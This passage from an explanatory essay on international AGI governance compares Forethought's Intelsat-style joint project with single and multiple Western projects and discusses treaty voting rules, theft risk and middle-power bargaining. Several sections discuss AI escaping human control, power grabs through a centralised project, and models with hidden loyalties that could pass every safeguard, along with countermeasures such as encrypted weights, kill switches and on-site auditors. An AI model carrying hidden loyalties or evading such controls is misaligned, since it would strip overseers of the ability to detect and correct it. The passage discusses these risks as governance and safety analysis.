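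That influence depends heavily on the drafting. The main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision, but the attached draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could make every major decision alone, despite the two-thirds rule. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23% on offer and the count ignored their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 68%. The partners' protection therefore comes from the six-founder requirement, and they should insist on having it in the treaty.

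Other countries would benefit modestly. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would receive roughly $600 million from each $1 trillion of profit, or about $11 a person. The United States would receive $520 billion, about $1,500 a person, though it would also have paid for 52% of the project. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything.

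Intelsat's history supports the claim that a joint commercial project can work. Its members began with interim terms and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, domestic satellites, regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took away its customers, and governments privatised it in 2001. But Intelsat's members could renegotiate from a strong position because its satellites gave nobody military control over them. Members of an AI project would negotiate permanent terms up to five years after the project had built AGI, when whoever controlled the AI might see no reason to bargain.

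### One project or several

Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a narrower choice, between one centralised Western project and several competing ones. It compares their effects on racing, security against theft and concentration of power.

A merger would end most racing among Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks governments could prevent some of this racing by regulating several developers, who would also have reasons to scrutinise one another and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's chips might build a larger lead, which would give it time to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to cut off the chip supply by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China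 would also find it politically difficult to stop at the critical moment.

A single project has fewer security systems to defend against theft and can draw on government protection, but it is also a more attractive target. If each of five separate projects had an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would be safer unless the extra attacks raised its risk above 41%. Forethought expects centralisation to help more against terrorists and criminals than against China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would want the model even more.

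Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion about a national project run by the US government. They rate the risk of misuse as low, compared with high under light regulation, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. They rate the risk of war as high because other countries would see the project as an attempt to dominate them.

Forethought thinks centralising AI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, less reason to sell its best AI to the public and closer ties to the government. Forethought calls this conclusion very uncertain, but says nobody should be confident of the opposite.

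The conclusion also depends on a disputed estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the risk below 10%, and accept that a much higher risk could outweigh their fear of concentrated power. Researchers at MIRI expect such a catastrophe by default, so they have much more reason to accept a monopoly, provided that it slows development.

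Forethought first argued against centralising AI development and later tentatively favoured a joint project, but the two positions are compatible. The joint project is attractive mainly when compared with one that the United States runs alone, because eight partners can demand checks that Congress might not. Forethought still lists abuse of concentrated power among the joint project's drawbacks relative to well-regulated private companies. A government that isn't about to nationalise AI therefore has much less reason to want a joint project.

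### With no rivals left

Several developers can watch one another. Amazon was able to find the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 partly because it builds AI itself. A single project would have no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its weaknesses. If its leaders used their AI to seize power, nobody else would have comparable systems to resist them. Forethought also asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

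The best reply is to enforce the rules physically. Under the Intelsat plan, no country could decrypt a model's weights without the agreement of six founders, if engineers can make this work. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. If the United States withdrew access from its partners, as it did with Fable 5, six of the other eight could in principle decrypt the model and run it in the data centres outside the United States, whereas a kill switch alone would only let them shut it down for everyone.

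This protection is weaker while the model is running, because chips have to process the decrypted weights. A faction that took over an American data centre then might not need anyone's consent. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the UN authority's plants would need about 12 months to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. Someone who seized a working AI system could start using it the same day. The partners would have to notice and react within hours, and they might hesitate to switch off systems that their own hospitals and armies relied on.

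Hidden loyalties are even harder to guard against, because a compromised model could pass every safeguard with the founders' approval. Forethought's draft treaty would require constraints that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but someone would still have to check that the developers had complied. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialised internal audit beyond ordinary government oversight, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends a plan for responding to a power grab from inside the project.

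A usurper may dismiss internal auditors first, so each founding government would need its own experts on site, with the right to report home. Baruch's second argument for a single operator was that an authority must lead the world in knowledge to detect misuse by others. If so, outsiders who know less than the authority may be unable to detect misuse by its own staff. MAGIC's secrecy rules would make detection even harder. Its scientists would work in separated groups, sign agreements enforceable by prison and be barred from similar work after they left. These rules deter theft, but they would also discourage a scientist from warning the public.

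Governments could preserve some outside expertise by leaving other developers in business. The Intelsat plan allows training runs above its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP if the organisation approves and can verify that the resulting model will not be able to automate much of AI research. Forethought also suggests making the leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Rivals would then have systems good enough to examine the leader's work and perhaps resist it. However, more organisations would hold strong models, which brings back part of the risk of misuse that a single project was supposed to remove.

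### What middle powers could demand

A joint project would need the consent of the United States, which already leads in AI and might prefer to continue alone. Forethought suggests that a few other democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with Washington. They could offer to share the cost and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. The rival would be an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that broke into an industry dominated by American manufacturers.

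Europe took a step in that direction in February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the plan to CERN. The fund would give European scientists and companies shared computing power but, unlike the joint projects described above, would not restrict what anyone else builds. It is small compared with the projected cost of a single leading system in 2030, so a coalition with that budget might stay close behind the leading developers but would struggle to overtake them.

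An Airbus for AGI would protect its members against coercion, but it would also add a competitor to the race. It works best as a bargaining threat if the coalition never has to carry it out. Some of the other threats Forethought lists, such as cutting corners on safety or selling model weights to China, are worse because carrying them out would cause the dangers the coalition wanted a joint project to prevent.

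Countries could also coordinate without a joint laboratory. Forethought has proposed that when AI crosses agreed thresholds of ability, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties. In 1946, negotiators had six months between Baruch's speech and the vote and still failed to reach agreement. A month would be enough only if governments arrived with nearly finished drafts. Middle powers could begin writing them now without anyone's permission.
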